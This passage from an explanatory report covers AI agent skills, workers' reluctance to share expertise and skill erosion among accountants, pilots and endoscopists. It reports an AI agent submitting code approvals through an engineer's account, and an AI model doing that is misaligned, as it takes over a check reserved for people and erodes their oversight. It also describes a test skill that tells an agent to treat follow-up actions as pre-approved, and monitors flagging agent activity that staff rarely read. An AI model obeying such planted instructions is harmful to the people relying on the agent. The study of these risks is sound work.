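The tool works only if the employee first writes everything down, so the private copy is the document the company wanted. Keeping it may be risky for the employee, because details of company systems are often confidential. A milder tool by another developer, keep-a-hand.skill, helps people identify the judgment that is hardest to replace and hand over only their standard procedures.

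### Sharing with a colleague or with an AI system

A tool's popularity does not show how many people would refuse to share. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly in an experiment with 61 full-time professionals in management, sales, human resources and marketing.

Each person spent about an hour on a simulated task in their own field. A salesperson, for example, negotiated with a customer who wanted a bigger discount than the salesperson could approve. Participants wrote down what they would do and why, then answered questions from two simulated coworkers. A language model turned this into a draft agent skill, which the participants could correct. The researchers then asked whether the company could add the material to a shared repository. They randomly varied whether the question described the repository's users as human professionals or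 AI systems.

| Who would reuse the material | Agreed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 30 of 31 (97%) | 1 |
| AI systems | 23 of 30 (77%) | 7 |

Most people in both groups agreed, but refusals were much more common for AI. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.026), but if one of the seven had agreed, the same test would give p = 0.053, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Song and colleagues found broadly the same pattern when participants decided whether to contribute to a real repository.

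Song and colleagues report reasons only for each whole group, so the study doesn't show exactly why those seven refused. People in the AI group expected to lose more of the influence that their expertise gave them (4.1 on a scale of 1 to 7, against 3.1 in the human group) and more control over how others would interpret it (4.7 against 3.9). Five of them worried about being replaced, compared with one person in the human group. Sixteen people in the human group mentioned the benefit to others, compared with eight in the AI group. The worry that readers would take their advice out of context was about equally common in both groups, and it is a reasonable fear about any written rule.

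Song and colleagues asked what would make people more willing to share. The AI group rated receiving credit and being able to correct or withdraw the material later more highly than the human group did. Xerox's technicians had asked for credit, and they could correct or withdraw their material because they still worked at the company.

The participants were paid volunteers who used AI often at work, and nobody's job depended on the answer. Employees who expect layoffs might refuse more often, or might have no choice.

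### Why withholding can be rational

Money does not remove the reluctance. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises an experiment in which 971 online survey workers could earn a $10 bonus by sharing their past answers. Among the half who first watched a video explaining that companies can train AI on records of people's work, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the half whose video left this out. Survey answers are very different from twenty years of experience, but these people answer surveys for pay, and those who refused gave up the bonus.

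Cullen, Li and Li (2025), who ran the experiment, also model the decision in *Labor as Capital*. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a claims handler at the freight company produces work worth 100 a year. The handler and the company split equally what the company gains by employing the handler, so without an agent each gets 50 a year.

Suppose the handler writes down everything in the first year. In the second year, an agent could produce 60 without any handler, so employing a handler adds only 40, and the handler gets 20. Now suppose the handler withholds some knowledge. Output in the first year falls to 70 because colleagues don't get the handler's help, but the agent could produce only 20 alone in the second year. The handler gets 35 in the first year and 40 in the second.

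| | Handler, both years | Company, both years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 50 + 50 = 100 | 50 + 50 = 100 | 200 |
| Handler shares everything | 50 + 20 = 70 | 50 + 80 = 130 | 200 |
| Handler withholds | 35 + 40 = 75 | 35 + 60 = 95 | 170 |

The handler does better by withholding than by sharing, but both sides do worse than they would without the agent. With these numbers, the company would gain by promising never to build the agent, if the handler believed the promise. Cullen and colleagues prove that this can happen under some conditions, but not that it usually does. A more capable agent, or one that made the handler faster, would change the totals.

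In an earlier version of the study, 70 per cent of the workers who saw the AI-training video wanted a right to sell their own data. The model shows how such a right could backfire. If ten handlers know nearly the same things, the company needs only one of them to sell, so refusing gives a handler little bargaining power. Each sale also weakens the other nine in their next pay negotiation. If the ten own the knowledge together and bargain as a group, the company gets either everything or nothing, and they can claim a share of the gain. The model assumes that the group can agree, which a real union might find difficult.

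### Taylor, Braverman and the stopwatch

Managers collected workers' knowledge long before computers. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer who had risen from the shop floor to foreman, argued in *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911) that managers should gather their workmen's traditional knowledge, classify it, and reduce it to rules. He admitted that the workmen together knew far more than a foreman, and he knew that they withheld what they knew. Men who worked faster on piece rates had seen employers cut the rate, so they worked slowly and hid how quickly they could do the job. Taylor blamed the pay system more than the men, and promised higher wages to those who followed the new methods.

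He had assistants time workers with a stopwatch, break each job into small movements and test which ones were necessary, so he did not have to rely on asking. This got round both deliberate silence and people's inability to describe everything they do. Meta took a similar approach in April 2026, when it began recording employees' keystrokes, mouse clicks and screens to train agents. Luo and colleagues report that some employees called the company an "employee data extraction factory". Anti-distillation tools can't protect against this kind of collection, because the employee never submits a file.

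Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, gave the best-known critique of Taylor in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He argued that Taylor's system separated the planning of work from its execution. Once managers held the knowledge, they could divide a craft into simple tasks, hire cheaper workers for each and control how they did it. Workers lost bargaining power, and the trade could no longer train successors because nobody learned the whole job.

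Part of Braverman's argument fits the freight company. Its agent skill takes the planning away from the people who handle claims, and the reviewer who approves finished letters has one narrow task. But the agent also takes over the execution, including the dull parts, and the call-centre tool made the least experienced workers better instead of cheaper and less able. Later critics objected that Braverman paid too little attention to workers' resistance, and the anti-distillation tool is a good example of that resistance.

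### The case for writing it down

Employers and colleagues both have good reasons to ask workers to write down what they know. When someone leaves without notes, the people who stay have to work out again what that person knew, usually while doing that person's job as well as their own. The copy in Shandong spared the remaining staff the routine questions. A written file also saves a specialist from answering the same question every week, which was why Siemens built its agent.

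Collecting a team's knowledge is easier to defend than collecting an individual's. An engineer at a cloud-computing company in Seattle told Luo and colleagues that the team had put its security checks into agent skills for a first review of new code, and that it was not distilling any one person. Engineers learn much of what they know about a company's systems at the company's expense, often from colleagues, so it would be strange for one of them to keep the only record of the memory leak.

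How a company collects knowledge also affects the quality of the knowledge it collects. Xerox's technicians wrote tips without pay because the tips helped people they knew, carried their names and could be corrected later. A company that asks an employee for a file in their last week gives them little reason to write it carefully, and then loses the person most able to correct it.

### Who owns what an employee knows

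An employment contract usually gives the employer the documents that an employee writes at work, but it is less clear about the judgment behind them. Qian and Yu (2026) argue in *When workers become 'skills'* that data protection law mainly governs personal data and intellectual property law covers authored works, so a person's way of deciding falls between the two. The rule about HTTP calls, for example, is too short and general to be anyone's creative work, it identifies nobody, and the employee may have learned it in an earlier job. The employer can therefore write it down, and the employee can take it to the next company.

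The law offers more protection when the copy is recognisable as a particular person. Luo and colleagues describe Li Yao, a former video editor whose old company was still using her voice in advertisements, without her consent, nearly a year after she resigned. Under China's Civil Code, an AI-generated voice or style that the public can recognise as a particular person may infringe that person's rights. This gives some protection against the behaviour track of colleague.skill but almost none against the capability track, which does the work.

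The use of chats and emails as sources is also open to challenge because they contain personal information. Chinese law allows employers to process such data only where it is necessary for managing staff, and lawyers disagree about whether copying a former employee meets that test. Yu Zehui, a lawyer in Beijing, told Luo and colleagues that a clause giving work products to the company does not entitle it to use personal information for AI training indefinitely. Consent from the person copied would not settle every question, because the chats include other people's messages.

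Chinese courts have so far helped workers on a different question, whether a company may dismiss them or cut their pay because AI can do the job. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) reports the case of a graphics designer in Guangzhou whose employer dismissed him with 41,000 yuan in severance after AI took over his work. The court ruled the dismissal illegal, ordered the company to pay another 35,000 yuan, and noted that employers should first offer other positions or training. In Hangzhou, according to Caixin Global, a court awarded 261,000 yuan (about $38,300) to a worker whose company had used AI as grounds for cutting his pay by 40%.

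Neither decision determines who owns codified expertise. But they reduce one of the risks that Song's participants named, because an employee who helps build an agent would have some protection if the agent then took over the job. That protection may be hard to use. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told Michigan Public that the state does not rigorously enforce its own laws.

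Wang Tianyu, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants a "data dividend" that would pay workers a share of the value their expertise creates. That share is hard to measure when an agent draws on hundreds of people's chats. Workers would also have trouble proving their contribution, because they lose access to internal systems when they leave and companies rarely say whose records they used. Proof should be easier with agent skills than with trained models, because the skill file is readable and colleague.skill records where its material came from. A company could show that record to departing employees and let them remove anything they had not agreed to share.

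## An accounting firm that lost its asset-accounting software

A company can lose expertise even when nobody leaves. In 2015 an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees dropped a program that had handled the difficult task of asset accounting for years, and its accountants found they could no longer do it themselves. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) traced how this happened, using the invented names AccComp for the firm and FAMSyst for the program. This is the closest documented case to a company losing an agent skill that its staff had come to depend on.

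### What the software did and what the staff did

Fixed assets are things a business keeps for years, such as buildings, vehicles and machines. Accountants spread the cost of each one over its working life, a process called depreciation. In Finland, where AccComp is based, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the depreciation it reports for tax.

Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000 (the figures are invented). The accountant writes off €10,000 a year in the accounts, but on the tax return deducts €25,000 in the first year and €15,000 in the second. After two years the machine is worth €80,000 in the accounts and €60,000 for tax, and the accountant must track the €20,000 difference. Untracked differences can build up across hundreds of assets until they are very hard to trace. The law changes often and gives little practical guidance, so accountants learned the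 work mainly by doing it.

Until 2008 AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand. After that, they entered each asset's price and chose a depreciation method. FAMSyst then calculated both sets of figures, allocated the differences and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. The accountants sent the reports in, answered any questions and remained legally responsible for the figures.

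FAMSyst held more of the expertise than most of the systems described so far. Users could press F1 to see how the program had processed an item, or export a calculation to Excel to follow it. The program's maker updated it whenever the law changed. Poor codification therefore does not explain what happened to the accountants.

### How the loss came to light

The researchers found the case by accident in November 2016, when they were interviewing AccComp's staff about automation in general and three experienced accountants said they were struggling with fixed assets. The team then concentrated on that problem. By 2020 it had held 25 interviews with 16 people, including two at FAMSyst's maker and one at the national association of accounting firms. The interviewers avoided the term "skill erosion" unless the interviewee raised it first.

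AccComp's management had wanted a single accounting system for everything, but the new one had no functions for fixed assets. The accountants asked for some without knowing everything they needed. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same case, describes a "luxury feature" that the company left out of the new package. The feature allocated depreciation differences, which FAMSyst had done automatically. Some of the accountants had not known that anybody needed to do this, and nobody did it for two years.

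The balance sheets stopped matching, and the tax office and clients began to ask questions. One client wanted to know how it could trust AccComp's figures. The firm had to hire consultants from FAMSyst's maker to trace the differences and correct the reports.

Nothing revealed the problem during the seven years AccComp used the program. Auditors and the tax office did not complain. When the tax office asked about an unusual item, FAMSyst's output usually contained a suitable explanation, which the accountants pasted into their reply. Managers saw that the work took less time but never tested whether anyone could do it without the program.

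A simple question would have been enough. The head of the unit, who was highly proficient in this work, asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report came from, and the accountant said they came from the FAMSyst report. Any manager could have asked the same question while the program was still running.

The evidence is limited because it rests on what people remembered, only four of them had experienced the loss themselves, and nobody measured their ability before or after. One of the four, an accountant, had never done this work without FAMSyst, so she had never acquired the competence to do it unaided.

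### The skill-erosion cycle

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe two loops, one for the person and one for the firm. The loop for the person runs as follows:

1. The task is slow and difficult, so the accountant hands it to the software.
2. The software gets it right every time, and the accountant stops worrying about it.
3. The accountant pays less attention to the task.
4. The accountant forgets how parts of it work and doesn't learn the new rules.
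5. Doing the task unaided is now harder than before, which is a reason to rely on the software even more.

In the firm's loop, the time saved improves results, so managers see no sign of trouble and don't insist on training. The accountants then become even less attentive. AccComp had taken one precaution, appointing a "key user" who attended outside courses and taught the others. The outside courses were voluntary for everyone else, and one accountant recalled tuning out during the internal sessions, expecting the software to handle any changes. The key user left soon after the firm dropped FAMSyst.

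The researchers think that step 3 is the best place to break the cycle. They call the attention that fades there "mindful conduction", by which they mean staying alert to what one is doing (it has nothing to do with meditation). It has three parts:

| Kind of attention | What it involves | What FAMSyst offered | What the accountants did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity awareness | Doing the steps, or following them as the software does them | Explanations through the F1 key and Excel exports | Seldom looked at them |
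| Competence maintenance | Keeping up with tax law | Notices of changes, a manual and training courses | Left the changes to the software |
| Output assessment | Checking a report before sending it | Statements explaining unusual items | Sent reports unexamined and copied the statements |

Each kind of attention had a tool to support it, but the accountants barely used these tools. "Surely you give up thinking about things for yourself," one of them said. The explanations may even have made matters worse, because knowing they were there was reassuring.

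On this view, an accountant could rely on FAMSyst for every calculation and still pay attention by examining the results. That would fit the evidence from the call-centre workers, who still chose every reply and kept their gains when their tool went down.

However, the researchers built the model to fit one firm's history and had no second firm for comparison. Accountants at two other firms found it convincing, but that only makes it plausible. A simpler explanation is that competence fades without practice, as Bainbridge argued, however attentive the person is. The AccComp case cannot show which explanation is right, because the accountants there stopped practising and stopped paying attention at about the same time. The difference matters for designing safeguards. Reviewers need to read the explanations and check the output if competence depends on attention, and they also have to do some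 of the work by hand if it depends on practice.

### Two years to rebuild

The accountants' recovery suggests that practice mattered a good deal. They could still open old client files in FAMSyst, so they exported its calculations to Excel and worked out how it had arrived at each figure. One said that checking tax figures this way was painstaking but made the whole process clearer. The accountants also studied the tax rules and the FAMSyst manual, solved example cases in workshops and wrote manuals of their own. Management made outside courses compulsory.

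By mid-2017, about two years after the firm dropped the program, the accountants' competence was clearly improving. The researchers do not say whether or when it returned to its earlier level. One accountant who used to do mainly general bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets, and was not pleased about it.

Few people still had the knowledge. The head of the unit had it, and the team leader had some of it, though he said that the team's skills had eroded. The best source was FAMSyst's maker, so the firm had to pay for advice from the company whose software it had just stopped paying for. The head of the unit required accountants to work out answers among themselves before going to the team leader, who had previously ruled on every question.

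The accountants' loss of skill might never have hurt the firm if it had kept FAMSyst. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the accounting manager still considered the software highly beneficial and blamed his team's complacency. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues agree that forgetting an obsolete skill does no harm. But these accountants were still answerable for the figures, and by law a serious error could lead to a tax increase for the client or, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant.

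### Does anyone read the agent skill?

FAMSyst's users could read its explanations but could not change its rules. Users of an agent skill can do both, so in principle they are better able to stay competent. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026), a guide for skill authors, advises reading a third-party skill in full before using it.

There is little direct evidence on whether people inspect agent skills carefully before installing them. In *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills*, Wen, Chinn and Bai (2026) gave three skills to 22 students on two cybersecurity courses. Each skill included a harmless script, and the danger was in the written instructions or settings. One, for example, told the agent to treat related follow-up actions as already approved. The students needed guidance to look beyond the code to what the instructions allowed the agent to do. They had security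 training and knew they were inspecting the skills, so an office worker installing one to save time would probably look less closely.

Readers may not find much help in a skill file anyway. *Toward User Comprehension Supports for LLM Agent Skill Specifications* (Wen, 2026) searched 878 cybersecurity skill files for wording that would tell a person what to expect. About 92% named the inputs or tools the skill needed, but only 51% mentioned any limits and 19% gave an example. The search matched phrases automatically, so the percentages are approximate.

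Skill files also seem to improve slowly. Hong (2026), in *From Anatomy to Smells*, found that over 99% of the files in one collection broke at least one guideline for writing them, and that these flaws usually remained in later versions. Many of the flaws may be trivial, but people who regularly reread their files would probably have fixed more of them.

### How closely people check agents' work

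There is more evidence about output assessment, most of it from programming. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects in 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 37% in the later half. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.0 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to about 0.8 in the last tenth. Over the same months, approvals of code written by people in the same projects fell.

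The cycle predicts this at step 3, but better code could also explain it. The agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers would be right to approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They regard the drop in comments as a sign of habit, but a reviewer who approves a change naturally has less to comment on, so the two trends are not independent evidence.

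Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, looks more closely at a London start-up with three engineers, including Manji, the technical lead. For two weeks in October 2026, every change to the main code needed approval from somebody other than its author. For 71 of the 263 changes, the only approval was submitted by an AI agent through Manji's account, and the records cannot show whether Manji had looked at them. Another engineer had agents read each change first, then checked what they found. This engineer usually read "a good part of the diff, but not every line" (the diff lists the changed lines).

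Both engineers said that reviewing helped when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real financial data or extreme values, and that reading the change alone added little. For the freight company's handlers, the equivalent would be to open the customer's photographs and the delivery receipt before approving a letter, instead of checking that the letter reads well.

At the largest AI companies, people see only a tiny part of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's reporting that automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week and that staff read about 50 of them. These checks are meant to detect misbehaviour and don't measure how carefully an engineer examines code before using it.

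### When nobody withdraws the file

AccComp's errors began when its managers withdrew the software, but an agent skill could begin to fail while still in use. FAMSyst's maker sold the program to many firms and employed people who followed the tax law. A company that writes its own agent skills must rely on its own staff to keep the rules current, and if they no longer understand the work, a rule may go out of date without anyone noticing.

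The model can change too. Joona Ruissalo, one of the researchers, described this risk in an interview for Athow's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating...* (2025). People who keep reusing an already checked prompt gradually stop thinking about the task. Then the AI company replaces the model, and the same prompt gives worse answers, but they can no longer tell. Agent skills face the same risk because they consist largely of instructions that a model has to interpret.

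However, today's agents make more visible mistakes than FAMSyst did. Esko Penttinen, another of the researchers, told Athow that the program had been "too perfect" in a way. A handler who finds a bad letter every morning has a reason to keep checking the letters, but loses that reason as the agent improves.

Ruissalo suggested regular workshops on unusual cases, practice without the software, and audits in which staff have to justify an output. In these audits, auditors would routinely ask the question that the head of AccComp's unit asked. At the freight company, an auditor could pick a refused claim and ask the handler who approved the letter why the company refused it. "Because of step 5" is the same kind of answer as "it came from the report". A handler who understands the claim could explain why the 60-day limit exists and whether this customer deserved an exception.

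The freight company could also prepare for having to relearn the work. AccComp's accountants had years of old cases, each with its full calculation, to help them reconstruct the method. A folder of finished refusal letters would teach a new handler much less, so the agent should save with each letter the evidence it used and the reason for its decision.

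## Airline pilots and endoscopists working without their tools

Nobody at AccComp measured how well the accountants could work without FAMSyst. Researchers have tested airline pilots and endoscopists more directly, by switching off their tools and scoring their performance. Pilots depend on computers that fly and navigate the aircraft. Endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera on a flexible tube, have recently begun to use AI that points out growths in the bowel.

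### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

An airliner's automation does several jobs. The autopilot moves the controls. The flight director calculates and displays the right control movements, so a pilot flying by hand can still follow them. The flight management computer holds the route, tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg. A warning system monitors the instruments and announces failures.

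In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator at a NASA research centre with different parts of this automation switched off. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, including 623 in the past year. Each flew with a copilot who carried out instructions but, at the researchers' request, offered no advice.

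The pilots could still handle the aircraft. On the way in to the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from 5 of 48 assigned altitudes when flying by hand and 1 of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They had more trouble in the busiest phase, the climb after an abandoned landing, when they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

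The researchers then took away the flight management computer. The pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and a chart, a skill they had all learned in training but no longer practised.

| Task | Pilots who made a significant error (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio to the beacon | 1 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
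| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 |

Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without an error. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. The pilots remembered how to operate the old equipment, but they made mistakes because they didn't go back to the chart to work out where they were and what had to happen next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of this in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work".

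In a 1971 experiment, pilots who stopped flying for four months similarly kept most of their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures, track their position and recognise abnormal situations.

### Noticing a fault and checking it

In the last part of the test, Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the warning system and made instruments fail. When the altimeter in front of the pilot began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 compared it with the cockpit's other altimeters, which were working. Twelve pilots, including all five who made no comparison, followed the faulty altimeter until they had left their assigned altitude.

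In another test, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong. All but one of the pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, meaning the wings were close to losing lift. Half of them set it off at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

A reviewer's work is more like navigation and fault-finding than steering. The freight company's claims handler has to keep the facts of each claim in mind, notice when something seems odd and check it against the evidence. The pilots were good at noticing that something was odd but more often failed to check it. A handler who doubts a letter but approves it without checking makes the same mistake.

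### Practice or attention

About every two minutes during the flights, a researcher asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task in hand, the flight more generally or something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time when the flight management computer was navigating and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Its correlation with the number of stall warnings was stronger, at 0.76.

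AccComp left open whether competence fades because people stop practising or because they stop paying attention. None of these pilots practised navigating by beacon, so a lack of recent practice can't easily explain why some did so much worse than others. Casner and colleagues suggest that the pilots who did better had kept following the route while the computer flew it.

The evidence for this is only a correlation among 16 people. Pilots who daydream may have been weaker navigators from the start, and the researchers had no earlier scores and no comparison group that had flown without automation. The silent copilot also made the test harder than a normal flight, where a second pilot would probably have caught some of the errors.

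### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist inspects the lining of the large bowel, mainly for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and removes any found. AI detection software analyses the video live and marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors' performance is usually measured by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. In *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) note that patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer afterwards.

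Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software at the end of 2021. As part of a trial, the centres switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after.

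The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so its size is quite uncertain. After adjusting for the patients' age and sex, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.69. Before the AI, doctors found an adenoma in 226 patients and none in 569, so the odds were 226/569 = 0.40. Multiplying by 0.69 gives odds of 0.27, or a detection rate of about 21.5%, close to the observed 22.4%.

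A fall of six points means that about one in 17 patients leaves with an adenoma that the doctor would previously have found. Most adenomas never become cancer, and the doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before (0.06 per colonoscopy in both periods). The study did not follow the patients to see who later developed cancer.

### Other explanations for the fall

Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the spare capacity to see people from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it.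 The researchers adjusted for these differences but could not adjust for any they didn't record. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether busier doctors had hurried.

The drop was also uneven. The five women doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. The women's results account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. People who score unusually well in one period tend to score closer to average in the next, even if their ability hasn't changed. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for the two centres with the highest initial rates, which also fell furthest.

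The doctors also did 734 colonoscopies with the AI switched on and found adenomas in 25.3% of them, still below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had the AI. If they had lost only their unaided ability, a good detection tool should have brought them back to at least their old rate. Either this tool helped very little, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, which would also explain part of the fall in their detection rate without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI when they compare it with the unaided work of doctors who have already come to rely on it.

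Three months is also a short time to lose an ability built over an average of 27 years. The doctors may have kept the ability and become less vigilant, as Budzyń and colleagues assume. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less over the image when they had AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected AI support. In their reply to letters about the study, they call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for better trials.

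### Norway, Japan and the United States

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a trial in Norway with a different design from the Polish study, which Yuichi Mori had also worked on. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The Norwegian detection rate counts any growth of at least 5 mm, so its level isn't directly comparable with the Polish one.

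| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegians found more growths while they had the AI. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed significantly from its starting rate, once the researchers had adjusted for the kinds of patients. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. The trial makes a large, lasting loss unlikely but could have missed a smaller one.

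Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary and disappear once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegians may also have relied little on the AI, since it didn't improve their results and some found its sound signal disturbing. Finally, the Norwegian measure ignores growths under 5 mm, so it would have missed a loss confined to the smallest adenomas.

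A longer study at one Japanese centre used an arrangement closer to the Polish one. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years while half of the examination rooms had AI. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies on matched patients and found no decline in detection in the rooms without AI. Doctors whose detection rate was at least 25% at the start kept improving in those rooms, while the others stayed about the same. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had developed the AI system. Doctors may also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

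A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But invasive cancers are usually easier to spot than small adenomas, so such a large gap may mean that the two sets of rooms received different kinds of patients despite the matching.

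In the largest study, the US Veterans Health Administration gave AI devices to 42 randomly selected facilities and compared them with 97 others, covering over 334,000 colonoscopies (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The published results don't include how doctors who had used the devices performed without them, so they show the benefit of having AI but not the effect of losing it. An accompanying editorial warned that AI could act as a crutch for trainees and hide a lack of ability until the AI was removed, as happened to AccComp's accountants.

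Radiology has large trials of doctors working with AI but little evidence on how well they work without it afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of over 100,000 women in which AI support raised the number of cancers found by mammography from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial compared AI-supported reading with the standard method and did not later test how well the doctors read scans without AI. Of the nine main studies in the review, only the Polish one measured doctors' unaided work after they had got used to AI, and the review includes no such study of radiologists or pathologists. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* finds no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans.

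### Is the unaided ability worth keeping?

Some lost abilities stop mattering. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, the technology can deal with many of those complications, so surgeons no longer need to open the abdomen for them.

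The pilots still remembered how to navigate by radio beacon, a skill that, by this argument, nobody should mind them losing. They had trouble keeping track of the flight, which they also need to do when supervising the computer. Endoscopists are in a similar position because the AI devices at the Veterans facilities did not increase detection of sessile serrated lesions, another type of growth that can lead to cancer. Patients still depend on the doctor to find what the AI does not mark.

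### Practising without the tool

One remedy is to practice without the tools, and many airlines already let pilots switch off the automation occasionally. Of the 16 pilots Casner and colleagues studied, 11 flew without the autopilot at least sometimes. They left the flight director on, though, and Casner and colleagues think this probably isn't enough to keep their instrument reading sharp, since the flight director has already computed what to do. Rules about recent experience bar pilots from flying on instruments after more than six months of inactivity, but they don't affect someone who flies 600 hours a year while a computer navigates.

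What pilots practise also seems to matter. Seven of the pilots had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they handled the three faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. They recommend more frequent practice in navigating and diagnosing faults, perhaps on computer-based simulators, for which they cite good evidence. They also propose that pilots monitor the automation more actively, but doubt that people can stay focused on a system that seldom fails.

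In endoscopy, the remedy is still mostly a proposal. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the Polish study in a letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. In another letter, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend AI-off sessions for trainees.

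Both the Polish and the Japanese doctors in effect already had regular AI-off sessions. After the AI arrived, the Polish doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more than a hospital would be likely to schedule as practice. If their decline was real, unaided work alone didn't prevent it. The Japanese doctors worked without AI in half of the rooms and did not decline. The two results conflict, and no trial has compared doctors who have such sessions with doctors who don't.

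Feedback might make the sessions more useful. An endoscopist who misses an adenoma usually gets no sign of it that day, whereas a pilot who follows a faulty altimeter soon hears an alert. A hospital could run the AI out of the doctor's view during an unaided colonoscopy and then, before the patient leaves, show the doctor anything it marked that the doctor had passed over. The patient would still benefit from the AI, and the doctor would learn what to look for. None of these studies tried this.

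Auditing unaided work is simpler to arrange but needs many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the AI arrived and about 820 from after. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the three months before it arrived. At that pace, one doctor would need about five years to do 820, so an audit could show that a group of doctors had declined, but it could rarely show which of them needed more practice.

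## Programmers who learn a new library with AI help

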